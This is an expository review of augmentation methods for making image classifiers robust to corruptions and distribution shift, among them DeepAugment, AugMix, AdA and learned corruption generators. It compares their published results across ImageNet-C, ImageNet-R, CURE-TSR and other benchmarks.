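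MDA and MRT never differ by more than 2.5 points, possibly because MRT's published algorithm adds up the loss over a whole batch before comparing draws. Codes that are hard for some pictures will be easy for others, so the totals vary little between draws. Suppose each picture's loss varies independently between draws, with a standard deviation of 1. In the worst of ten draws, the loss would typically be about 1.5 above average for a single picture, but the mean loss for a batch of 64 would be only about 0.19 above average, so MRT would be close to choosing at random.

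Wong and Kolter compared random and worst-case codes on CIFAR-10, using a generator that had learned 12 corruptions. They also tested three corruptions absent from training. The last column gives accuracy when a search picks the most harmful code within the largest radius they tested.

| Training | Clean | Familiar corruptions | Unfamiliar corruptions | Worst-case codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
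| Original corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Generator, random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Generator, worst-case codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

The search hardly changed accuracy on ordinary corrupted pictures, but it improved worst-case accuracy by 12 points. The worst-case test uses the same generator as the training, so it does not measure resistance to changes the generator cannot make.

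Training with the generator also worked better than training on the original corrupted pictures, but for changes in lighting the results were mixed. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, to train networks that label the materials in a scene. Direct training on these photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.5% for random codes and 41.7% for worst-case codes. But when a search picked the most harmful lighting, the network trained on worst-case codes did best, with 35.4% compared with 27.1% for direct training.

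### Snow and rain on traffic signs

In *From Snow to Rain* (January 2026), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues compared these methods on CURE-TSR pictures with snow and rain. They trained on 19,610 clear pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested on 3,334 pictures at each of five severity levels. The pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifier had only four layers. They trained each classifier five times for 100 epochs and averaged the results.

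They also tested two hybrids that use MAT's gradient search. MDAT starts the search from a random code, and MRAT starts it from the worst of several random codes. The table shows the work each method does to alter a batch.

| Method | How it alters the pictures | Growth in work per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No alteration | Constant |
| AugMix | Handcrafted operations | Constant |
| Pixel-level adversarial training | 10 gradient steps on the pixels | With the number of steps |
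| MDA | 1 random code | Constant |
| MRT | Worst of 10 random codes | With the number of codes |
| MAT | 10 gradient steps on the code | With the number of steps |
| MDAT | 1 random code, then 10 gradient steps | With the number of steps |
| MRAT | Worst of 10 random codes, then 10 gradient steps | With codes plus steps |

MAT took the longest to train, followed by MRT, MDA, pixel-level adversarial training and standard training. MDA was slower than pixel-level training even though it needs no gradient search, probably because running the generator takes much more computation than running the small classifier. After training, all the classifiers take the same amount of computation to run.

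Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A classifier that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points. The table gives results at the highest severity, with generators set to that severity during training.

| Method | Snow: accuracy | Snow: calibration error | Rain: accuracy | Rain: calibration error |
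|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Below 70% | Above 30% | 57.9% | Above 30% |
| Pixel-level adversarial training | Below 70% | Above 30% | 54.0% | Above 30% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 32% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| MDA | 76.1% | About 20% | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| MRT | 76.2% | About 20% | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| MAT | 75.8% | About 20% | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| MRAT | Similar to MAT | Similar to MAT | 60.1% | 20.0% |

The generators clearly helped on snow. On rain, MDA improved accuracy by only 1.3 points over standard training, although its confidence was much better calibrated. The hybrids made small gains on mild and moderate snow but had no clear advantage over MAT at the highest severity.

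Training with milder rain, with the generator set to severity 2, raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1% for MDA and 70.2% for MAT. Very strong rain may hide too much of a small sign for the training picture to be useful. On snow, the stronger setting worked better in the heaviest conditions, adding 2 to 3 points for MRT and MDAT, while the milder setting gave better calibration in light snow.

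Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend MDA when computation is limited. At the highest severity, they found a statistically significant difference between the best MDA and MAT classifiers in only one of four tests, accuracy in rain, where MAT led by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2). With only five runs per method, the other tests could have missed small differences. MAT also ranked first when they combined the accuracy and calibration rankings across both weather types and all severities, while MDA was not in the top five.

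AugMix's poor results should be read with some caution, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out its usual consistency penalty. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found AugMix competitive or better on changes in brightness and contrast. The generators were also trained on examples of snow and rain, which AugMix did not have.

### When to train a generator

A learned generator makes sense when the expected change is known and examples of it are available. For a traffic-sign classifier that has to work in snow, unlabelled pictures of snowy signs are enough for Robey and colleagues' method. Wong and Kolter's method needs matched pairs, which are easy to make for software effects such as blur but much harder to photograph in changing weather.

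If there are no examples from the conditions where the classifier will be used, a generator can learn the differences between several styles already in the training set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach, using unlabelled pictures from the training styles. DeepAugment and AdA don't need several styles or examples from those conditions, so they suit cases where the conditions are unknown.

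This difference also affects comparisons on the standard tests. The generators in the ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10 experiments learned from the test corruptions themselves, which Wong and Kolter acknowledge is not the test's intended use. Their scores therefore measure how well a classifier can prepare for a known change, whereas DeepAugment and AdA were tested on changes that their training did not specifically target.

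## How much DeepAugment helps, and on which shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeepAugment on six kinds of unfamiliar image in 2020 and 2021, mostly with ResNet-50. It helped greatly with corruptions made by software, moderately with artistic renditions and real blur, and hardly at all with new places, camera angles or deliberately difficult photographs. The table gives their results for the first three, along with the error on ordinary photographs. Lower numbers are better throughout.

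| ResNet-50 training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Repainting in artistic styles | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% | 54.2% |
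| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Pixel-level adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 68.6% | 71.6% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes.

### Corrupted photographs

Multiplying each corruption score by AlexNet's error converts these mCEs into ordinary error rates. The standard classifier misclassified about 61% of the corrupted pictures, the DeepAugment classifier 47%, and the one trained with both augmentations 42%. On clean photographs, the three error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The gain from augmentation is therefore in robustness, whereas ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet came mostly from better overall accuracy.

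DeepAugment also lowered the mCE more than a much larger network did. In a separate set of experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues increased the network from 50 layers to 500, which lowered the mCE by 12.1 points, from 80.6 to 68.5. DeepAugment lowered it by 16.3 points without changing the network.

The improvement varies widely between corruptions. The next table gives the corruption error for each one and includes results for classifiers trained with only one of the two distortion networks.

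| Corruption | Standard | EDSR only | CAE only | Both | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 56 | 58 | 49 | −31 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 57 | 60 | 50 | −32 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 54 | 62 | 47 | −36 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 64 | 62 | 59 | −16 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 77 | 75 | 73 | −16 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 71 | 73 | 65 | −13 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 78 | 77 | 76 | −4 |
| Snow | 78 | 68 | 68 | 64 | −14 |
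| Frost | 75 | 64 | 66 | 60 | −15 |
| Fog | 66 | 64 | 60 | 58 | −8 |
| Brightness | 57 | 55 | 52 | 51 | −6 |
| Contrast | 71 | 64 | 66 | 61 | −10 |
| Elastic stretching | 85 | 78 | 80 | 76 | −9 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 46 | 63 | 48 | −29 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 67 | 78 | 67 | −10 |
| **mCE** | **76.7** | **64.0** | **67.0** | **60.4** | **−16.3** |

Four of the 15 corruptions, the three kinds of noise and pixelation, account for about half of the total improvement. The raw error rate fell from about 71% to 43% on Gaussian noise and from 55% to 34% on pixelated pictures. It fell only from 64% to 61% on zoom blur, the smear produced when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Someone using DeepAugment can therefore hope for a much larger benefit on noisy images than the improvement in mCE, but very little on zoom blur.

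Resistance to noise alone is fairly easy to get. Training on speckle noise lowered the score on Gaussian noise to 51, almost as far as DeepAugment did, but left motion blur at 77 and pixelation at 72. DeepAugment matched it on noise and also improved the scores on the other 12 corruptions.

EDSR alone did better than CAE alone on ImageNet-C but worse on ImageNet-R. The largest differences on ImageNet-C were on pixelation and JPEG compression. On JPEG compression, CAE alone scored a point worse than standard training, while EDSR alone scored ten points better. CAE did better on fog, brightness and most kinds of blur.

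Training with both networks worked better than training with either one alone on 13 corruptions, tied with EDSR alone on JPEG compression, and did two points worse than EDSR alone on pixelation. This supports using two different networks, but the second network also adds another copy of each photograph to the training data. Replacing the CAE copies with a second, independently perturbed set of EDSR copies would show how much of the benefit comes from CAE's different design and how much from having more copies.

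### Whether extra training explains the gain

DeepAugment's training set is three times the size of ImageNet's. If one epoch means one pass through the whole set, a DeepAugment classifier gets three times as many weight updates as a standard one trained for the same number of epochs. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the number of epochs or updates for any of their classifiers, and neither does the description of their released code.

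The table probably compares classifiers from separate training runs with different schedules, so small differences between them are hard to interpret. The baseline's scores, 76.7 and 23.9%, match those Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50 in 2019, so the baseline was probably an existing classifier. The AugMix scores match those of a released classifier that had trained for 180 epochs.

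The choice of code also affects the results. The standard ResNet-50 in the experiments on network size scored 80.6, which is 3.9 points worse than the baseline in the table, even though both used the same augmentation. A gap of that size between two methods could therefore come from the training set-up alone.

DeepAugment's gain of 16.3 points is much larger than that, and extra updates are unlikely to explain most of it. Longer training should normally help on ordinary photographs too, but DeepAugment reduced the error there by only 0.6 points. In Calian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used the same schedule for every method, DeepAugment still cut the error on corrupted pictures by more than half. On full-size ImageNet pictures, there is no control that trains a standard ResNet-50 for as many updates as the DeepAugment one.

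### Renditions and real blur

On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment lowered the error by 6.1 percentage points, or about 1,830 of the 30,000 renditions. AugMix alone lowered it by 5.0 points and the two together by 10.7, so the classifier seems to learn partly different things from each. The best ResNet-50 still misclassified more than half the renditions, compared with 8.0% of photographs of the same classes.

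With standard training, ResNet-152 had an error of 58.7%, about the same as ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, but it has more than twice as many parameters (60 million versus 25.5 million). Pretraining on ImageNet-21K reduced error by only 1.1 points, even though it used about ten times as many labelled pictures.

Of the ResNet-50 classifiers, the one trained with pixel-level adversarial training has the smallest gap between its error rates on renditions and photographs, 43.5 points compared with 45.2 for DeepAugment and AugMix together. As with blended random filters, the gap is small because the classifier did badly on photographs, getting 25.1% of them wrong. It also did worse on renditions than standard training did.

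Real Blurry Images tests whether robustness to artificial blur carries over to real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". With so few pictures, each error rate has a margin of about three points either way. DeepAugment's lead over AugMix is 0.2 points, or two photographs, so the two are tied. The 7.0-point gain from combining them is too large to be due to the choice of pictures.

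The gain was much smaller on real blur than on artificial blur. The next table compares the error on real blur with the average error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The ImageNet-C errors are not divided by AlexNet's.

| Training | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

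The combination reduced error by 20 percentage points on artificial blur and 7 on real blur. Methods that did better on one generally did better on the other, so ImageNet-C is useful for ranking methods on blur, but it overstates how much they help on real blur. This may be because blurry photographs on Flickr are also hard in ways that robustness to blur does not fix, such as the object being small, dark or partly out of view.

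### Storefronts, clothing and difficult photographs

StreetView StoreFronts contains Google StreetView pictures of businesses in 20 classes, such as bakery, bank and car wash. The training set has 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each distribution-shift test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.

DeepAugment made the classifier worse. Its error rose from 27.2% to 30.5% on North American pictures like those in the training set, and from 56.7% to 59.1% on French storefronts. The North American test set has 10,000 pictures, so the 3.3-point rise is too large to come from the choice of test pictures. The gap between North America and France shrank slightly, from 29.5 to 28.6 points, but only because error rose more on the North American pictures.

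Changes of year and camera did little harm to the standard classifier, whose error was between 27.7% and 28.6% on those tests, compared with 27.2% on familiar pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues could find no consistent visible difference between the cameras or years. French storefronts, by contrast, differ in their architecture and design. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation may mainly reduce a classifier's reliance on texture, or that existing augmentations are not varied enough to imitate a different style of building.

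Neither explanation accounts for the loss of accuracy on familiar storefronts. The distortions may have damaged useful detail. The lettering on a sign is often the easiest way to tell a bank from a dentist, and a network that smears an image can make small letters unreadable. A simple test would be to check whether the signs are still legible in a sample of distorted copies.

DeepFashion Remixed covers changes in how people photograph clothes. Its 48,000 training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. A picture can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision. For each kind of garment, average precision measures how reliably the classifier ranks pictures containing it above pictures without it, and the score is the mean over all kinds.

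Hendrycks and colleagues found that every method performed close to the baseline on the changed pictures. Any gains usually came with similar gains on familiar pictures, so the methods had improved clothing classification in general rather than robustness. Changes in the garment's size and in how much of it was hidden hurt performance most. Deleting rectangles from training pictures helped with hidden garments, but repainting the pictures in artistic styles helped more.

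ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A standard ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero, and random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. The scores below are accuracies, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9% |
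| ResNet-152, standard | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-50, standard | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152, standard | 22.4% |

DeepAugment's 1.3-point gain on ImageNet-A is small compared with the effect of more data or a different architecture. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced the dataset, describes improvement on it as possible but difficult. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped a great deal on ImageNet-A and hardly at all on renditions, while DeepAugment did the opposite, so a classifier's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the other.

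### The comparison with 1,000 times more data

The abstract of *The Many Faces of Robustness* states that DeepAugment outperforms models pretrained with 1,000 times more labelled data. The comparison is between a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix and another that was pretrained on Instagram pictures before training on ImageNet. The pretraining task was to predict the users' own hashtags on about a billion pictures, about 780 times as many as in ImageNet's training set.

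| ResNeXt-101 training | Ordinary photographs, error | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.7% | 66.7 | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| Instagram pretraining | 17.8% | 51.7 | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5 | 47.9% | 88.5% |

The claim is correct for ImageNet-C. The augmented classifier got about 35% of the corrupted pictures wrong, and the Instagram-pretrained classifier got about 41% wrong. The augmented classifier did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions, with its largest leads on impulse noise and glass blur, and worse on fog and brightness.

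The Instagram classifier won on the other three tests, with a very large lead on renditions and ImageNet-A. The claim also depends on combining DeepAugment with AugMix, since Hendrycks and colleagues give no results for a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment alone. Together, the two augmentations beat Instagram pretraining on software-made corruptions.

Hendrycks and colleagues question whether the ImageNet-R comparison is fair. People post plenty of art, toys and cartoons on Instagram, so this classifier may already have seen renditions in training. They point out that ImageNet-21K, a more controlled source of extra pictures, gave almost no improvement, and conclude that nobody can settle the question without examining the Instagram pictures.

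This is a good reason not to credit the Instagram result to robustness in general. But it makes no practical difference to someone who wants a classifier that recognises cartoons, because pretraining on pictures that include cartoons is a good way to get one. The objection also doesn't explain the result on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs and where pretraining cut the error by 35.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the augmentations.

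### The dispute over natural shifts

DeepAugment appeared while researchers were debating whether robustness to artificial image changes helps at all with real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it is created by modifying existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

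Like the relative mCE, their measure of robustness allows for a classifier's ordinary accuracy. Suppose one classifier gets 80% of familiar pictures right and 75% of unfamiliar ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second has the higher score on unfamiliar pictures, but it loses 14 points from the change and the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

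$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the familiar test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that the trend among standard classifiers predicts. A classifier on the trend line has $\rho = 0$. Because a method could raise $\rho$ simply by damaging ordinary accuracy, they also measure relative robustness,

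$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

where $f'$ is the classifier trained with the method and $f$ is the same classifier without it. A useful method should have a positive score on both.

Their main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's test set. Across classifiers with special training, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was a weak 0.24. Only training on much more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

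Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an early 2019 version of this work. They offered ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images as counterexamples because DeepAugment improved results on both, and both consist of unmodified images. They also cited evidence that ImageNetV2 is a weaker test than it appears. Classifiers lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but another group estimated that the drop would be only 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the pictures were selected.

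Taori and colleagues then evaluated the released DeepAugment classifiers with their own tests. The table gives effective robustness for the versions trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 14.2 points | 13.2 points |
| ImageNet-R | 10.2 points | 11.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | None | None |
| ObjectNet | None | None |

ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in many different settings. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 directly on four of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and it scored 13.3 points on that test. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment did slightly better, even though DeepAugment's distortions were not designed to imitate the test.

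The ImageNet-R result confirms Hendrycks and colleagues' finding by a stricter measure, effective robustness, which compares a classifier with standard classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary test images. Those classifiers would be expected to get about 37% of the renditions right, and this ResNet-50 got 46.8%. DeepAugment also had effective robustness on still frames from two collections of videos, about as much as classifiers trained on several corruptions at once. On the larger collection, of 2,530 frames, one of the classifiers trained on several corruptions was 4.8 points more accurate than expected and 5.0 points more accurate than a standard ResNet-50.

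DeepAugment was not the best method on ImageNet-R, even among classifiers trained only on ImageNet. A classifier that combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its internal signals had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Another, trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarial pictures to the training set, had the highest accuracy at 57.8%, compared with 52.1% for the DeepAugment ResNeXt-101. The AdvProp classifier used a network that is more accurate to begin with, so part of its lead does not come from robustness. Still, evidently not every version of adversarial training does as poorly as the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

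DeepAugment's results on renditions, real blur and video frames refute the claim that training on artificial distortions cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues' published paper makes a weaker claim, that such methods are often, but not always, ineffective.

Their weaker claim is that a good average score on corruptions does not predict robustness to natural shifts in general, and this has held up well. DeepAugment's results fit it, since the method gained 16.3 points on ImageNet-C but did worse on storefronts. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but they checked this only for blur and also conclude that no method they tested helped with every shift.

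Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on each corruption in the public ImageNet-C files with effective robustness on each natural test. The correlations fit the pattern of DeepAugment's successes and failures.

| Corruption | DeepAugment's gain (corruption error) | Correlation with ImageNetV2 | Correlation with ObjectNet | Correlation with video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 and 0.34 |
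| Pixelation | 29 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.62 and 0.46 |
| Brightness | 6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 and 0.39 |

DeepAugment helped most with noise, but robustness to noise is almost unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. It helped little with brightness changes, and robustness to those is the best single predictor of robustness on both datasets. It also did well on pixelation, and robustness to pixelation is correlated with robustness on video frames, where DeepAugment helped too.

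Despite these correlations, training on a particular corruption may not produce the matching natural robustness. Taori and colleagues tested a classifier trained on changes in colour saturation. It lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for a standard classifier. But when they took the worst result among neighbouring video frames, it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the standard classifier.

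The correlation between robustness to renditions and robustness to corruptions is 0.35 across all classifiers with special training or extra data, but 0.76 across those that use robustness methods other than adversarial training. The second group includes the DeepAugment classifiers, which did unusually well on both tests and may account for part of the correlation.

A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), took a position between the two sides. It accepted that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, and that the usual sets of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts poorly. It also found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and proposed three properties for choosing them. On this view, ImageNet-C is a weak general test partly because of which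 15 corruptions it averages, so a different selection could rank DeepAugment differently.

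## How much the adversarial search adds

On its own, AdA makes a classifier much more robust to corruptions, though less than DeepAugment does. Adding it to DeepAugment and AugMix makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10-C. The improvement on ImageNet-C is larger, but most of it comes from two of the 15 corruptions.

All of these results come from Calian and colleagues, who trained AdA, DeepAugment and AugMix classifiers with the same code and schedule. Every classifier is a ResNet-50. They trained the ImageNet classifiers on 128-pixel pictures but tested them on 224-pixel ones. This did little harm on clean photographs, where the standard classifier got 74.9% right, compared with 76.1% for the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. The smaller training size seems to have mattered more on corrupted pictures.

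### Corrupted pictures

The table gives the mCE with and without AdA (relative to AlexNet only for ImageNet-C).

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C, no AdA | CIFAR-10-C, AdA with EDSR | ImageNet-C, no AdA | ImageNet-C, AdA with EDSR | ImageNet-C, AdA with four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37 | 15.47 | 82.40 | 79.59 | 75.03 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 9.40 | 77.12 | 73.59 | 72.27 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 12.37 | 73.04 | 65.62 | 65.54 |
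| DeepAugment and AugMix | 7.99 | 7.83 | 70.05 | 64.31 | 62.90 |

AdA alone nearly halves the error on CIFAR-10-C, but AugMix and DeepAugment each do better without any adversarial search. On ImageNet-C, AdA with four distortion networks does about two points better than AugMix and about two points worse than DeepAugment. With EDSR as its only distortion network, it does worse than both.

On CIFAR-10-C, adding AdA to AugMix improves the score by 2.9 points, but adding it to DeepAugment slightly raises the error. Adding AdA to the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowers the error by 0.16 points, or about one corrupted picture in 600. This gain comes entirely from pixelated pictures, on which the error fell from 12.3% to 7.7%. The average error over the other 14 corruptions rose by nearly 0.2 points.

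The 7.83% was a record for CIFAR-10-C at the time, and much of the improvement came from DeepAugment. The first version of the paper, from April 2021, reports an earlier set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, some of which trained on ten DeepAugment copies of each picture instead of one. All the classifiers in the next table also used AugMix.

| DeepAugment copies per picture | mCE without AdA | mCE with AdA | Gain from AdA |
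|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13% | 8.80% | 4.33 |
| One | 10.15% | 8.58% | 1.57 |
| Ten | 8.11% | 7.83% | 0.28 |

The 7.83% classifier in the later version and the ten-copy classifier here have the same error on each of the 15 corruptions, so they are almost certainly the same classifier. The more random distortions a classifier has trained on, the less it gains from the search. Someone who already has a DeepAugment program can get most of the same benefit more simply by making more copies, at least on small pictures.

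### What AdA fixes on ImageNet

On ImageNet-C, adding AdA with four networks to DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the mCE by 7.15 points, which is too much to dismiss as variation between training runs. The next table gives plain error rates for six of the corruptions to show where the gain comes from.

| Corruption | Standard | AdA alone | DeepAugment alone | DeepAugment and AugMix | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
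| Gaussian noise | 73.2% | 76.3% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Motion blur | 70.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 60.1% | 54.7% |
| Fog | 46.1% | 41.9% | 43.8% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| Contrast | 63.3% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 39.6% |
| Pixelation | 72.4% | 37.8% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 36.3% |
| JPEG compression | 55.9% | 50.8% | 63.8% | 72.0% | 45.4% |

AdA alone made the classifier slightly worse on noise, where DeepAugment helps most. AdA cut the error on pixelation almost in half, while DeepAugment barely helped. This supports Calian and colleagues' view that the two methods produce complementary distortions.

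However, pixelation and JPEG compression account for 5.5 of the 7.15 points, and DeepAugment's weakness on them may result from the set-up. DeepAugment increased errors on JPEG-compressed pictures here, but in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, which used full-size pictures, it helped with both distortions, and pixelation was among its greatest successes.

One possible cause is the order of the steps. The program picks a stored DeepAugment copy and then shrinks it to 128 pixels, which averages away some of the pixel-level damage. AdA distorts the picture after the shrinking, so its damage isn't averaged away. This could explain why DeepAugment helped so little on pixelated pictures, but not why it worsened results on JPEG-compressed ones.

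DeepAugment lowered the mCE by 9.4 points in this study and by 16.3 in the original one. With AugMix added, the reductions were 12.4 and 23.1 points. There was therefore more error left for AdA to remove than there would have been at full size. AdA's best score of 62.90 is also much worse than the 53.6 that DeepAugment and AugMix reached in the original experiments, although the two figures are not closely comparable because the picture sizes differ. A test of all three augmentations at 224 pixels would show how much of AdA's advantage remains.

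### Renditions and new photographs

Greater robustness to corruptions came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table, from the first version of the paper, gives accuracies except for the mCE. ImageNetV2 is the set of new photographs that Taori and colleagues used as their main natural test.

| Training | ImageNet-C, mCE | Ordinary photographs | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
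| Standard | 82.40 | 74.85% | 62.97% | 18.04% |
| AugMix | 77.12 | 74.24% | 62.19% | 19.22% |
| AdA (EDSR) and AugMix | 73.59 | 74.28% | 61.58% | 23.65% |
| DeepAugment | 73.04 | 72.27% | 60.50% | 21.67% |
| AdA (EDSR, CAE) and AugMix | 72.23 | 71.44% | 59.29% | 25.54% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 70.05 | 71.56% | 60.11% | 22.32% |
| AdA (EDSR, CAE), DeepAugment and AugMix | 67.36 | 67.25% | 55.46% | 27.43% |

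The standard classifier is the most accurate on ImageNetV2, and the classifier with the best mCE is the least accurate, 7.5 points behind. Calian and colleagues say that AdA maintains generalisation on ImageNetV2, which is roughly true of AdA with EDSR and AugMix, which lost 1.4 points, but not of the combinations that did best on corruptions.

In every row, accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 11 to 13 points below accuracy on ordinary photographs. The augmentations barely changed this gap, so the classifiers did worse on ImageNetV2 because they were less accurate on photographs in general. By Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy, AdA would have gained little or nothing here.

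Accuracy on renditions followed the opposite pattern, rising as accuracy on photographs fell. The best combination in the later version of the paper reached 27.83% on ImageNet-R, 9.8 points above standard training. AdA contributed much of this gain. Combined with EDSR and AugMix, it beat DeepAugment with AugMix by 1.3 points on renditions, 1.5 on ImageNetV2 and 2.7 on ordinary photographs, and did worse only on corruptions. A user who expects drawings and new photographs more than noise might reasonably prefer the AdA combination.

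These ImageNet-R figures are not comparable with the error rates from the original DeepAugment experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reached 36.1% accuracy, twice the 18.04% here. Smaller training pictures are unlikely to explain the difference, since they lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only about one point. Calian and colleagues may have let their classifiers choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 200 in ImageNet-R, which would make the same pictures much harder to classify.

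CIFAR-10.1 tests natural generalisation with 2,000 new pictures collected in the same way as those in CIFAR-10. In the later version of the paper, accuracy on this set rose from 82.60% with standard training to 86.55% with AdA and EDSR, but the baseline was weak. The standard classifier in the first version scored 89.65%, higher than the later AdA classifier. Against that stronger baseline, AdA's 90.50% is a gain of 0.85 points, or 17 pictures.

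Adding more augmentations reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 as well. In the first version, AdA with AugMix scored 91.05%. Adding one DeepAugment copy per picture lowered this to 88.20%, and adding ten lowered it to 87.35%, while the error on corrupted pictures kept falling. Calian and colleagues conclude that the right combination depends on whether the user cares more about corruptions or natural shifts.

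### Attacks on individual pixels

AdA never changes pixels directly during its search, but it gives some protection against attacks that do. Calian and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers with a strong combination of existing methods. The table gives accuracy under attack for classifiers from the first version of the paper. The $\ell_\infty$ bound limits the change to each pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ bound limits the size of the change as a whole.

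| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 96.1% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepAugment | 94.3% | 55.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| AdA (EDSR) | 96.2% | 77.8% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| AdA (EDSR) and AugMix | 96.3% | 68.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| AdA (EDSR), DeepAugment (ten copies) and AugMix | 94.9% | 77.7% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

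The search makes its clearest difference here. AdA alone is far more resistant than DeepAugment alone, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Calian and colleagues suggest that small weight changes in the early layers of the distortion network act much like small changes to the pixels. Adding AugMix weakens the protection, perhaps because it runs after AdA's search.

Training directly against pixel attacks works much better. Perceptual adversarial training kept 33.3% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 1.0, compared with 0.99% for the best AdA combination. It also kept 28.7% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, while AdA's best combination kept 13.9% under an attack half that size. AdA therefore can't replace adversarial training when someone may deliberately tamper with the pixels.

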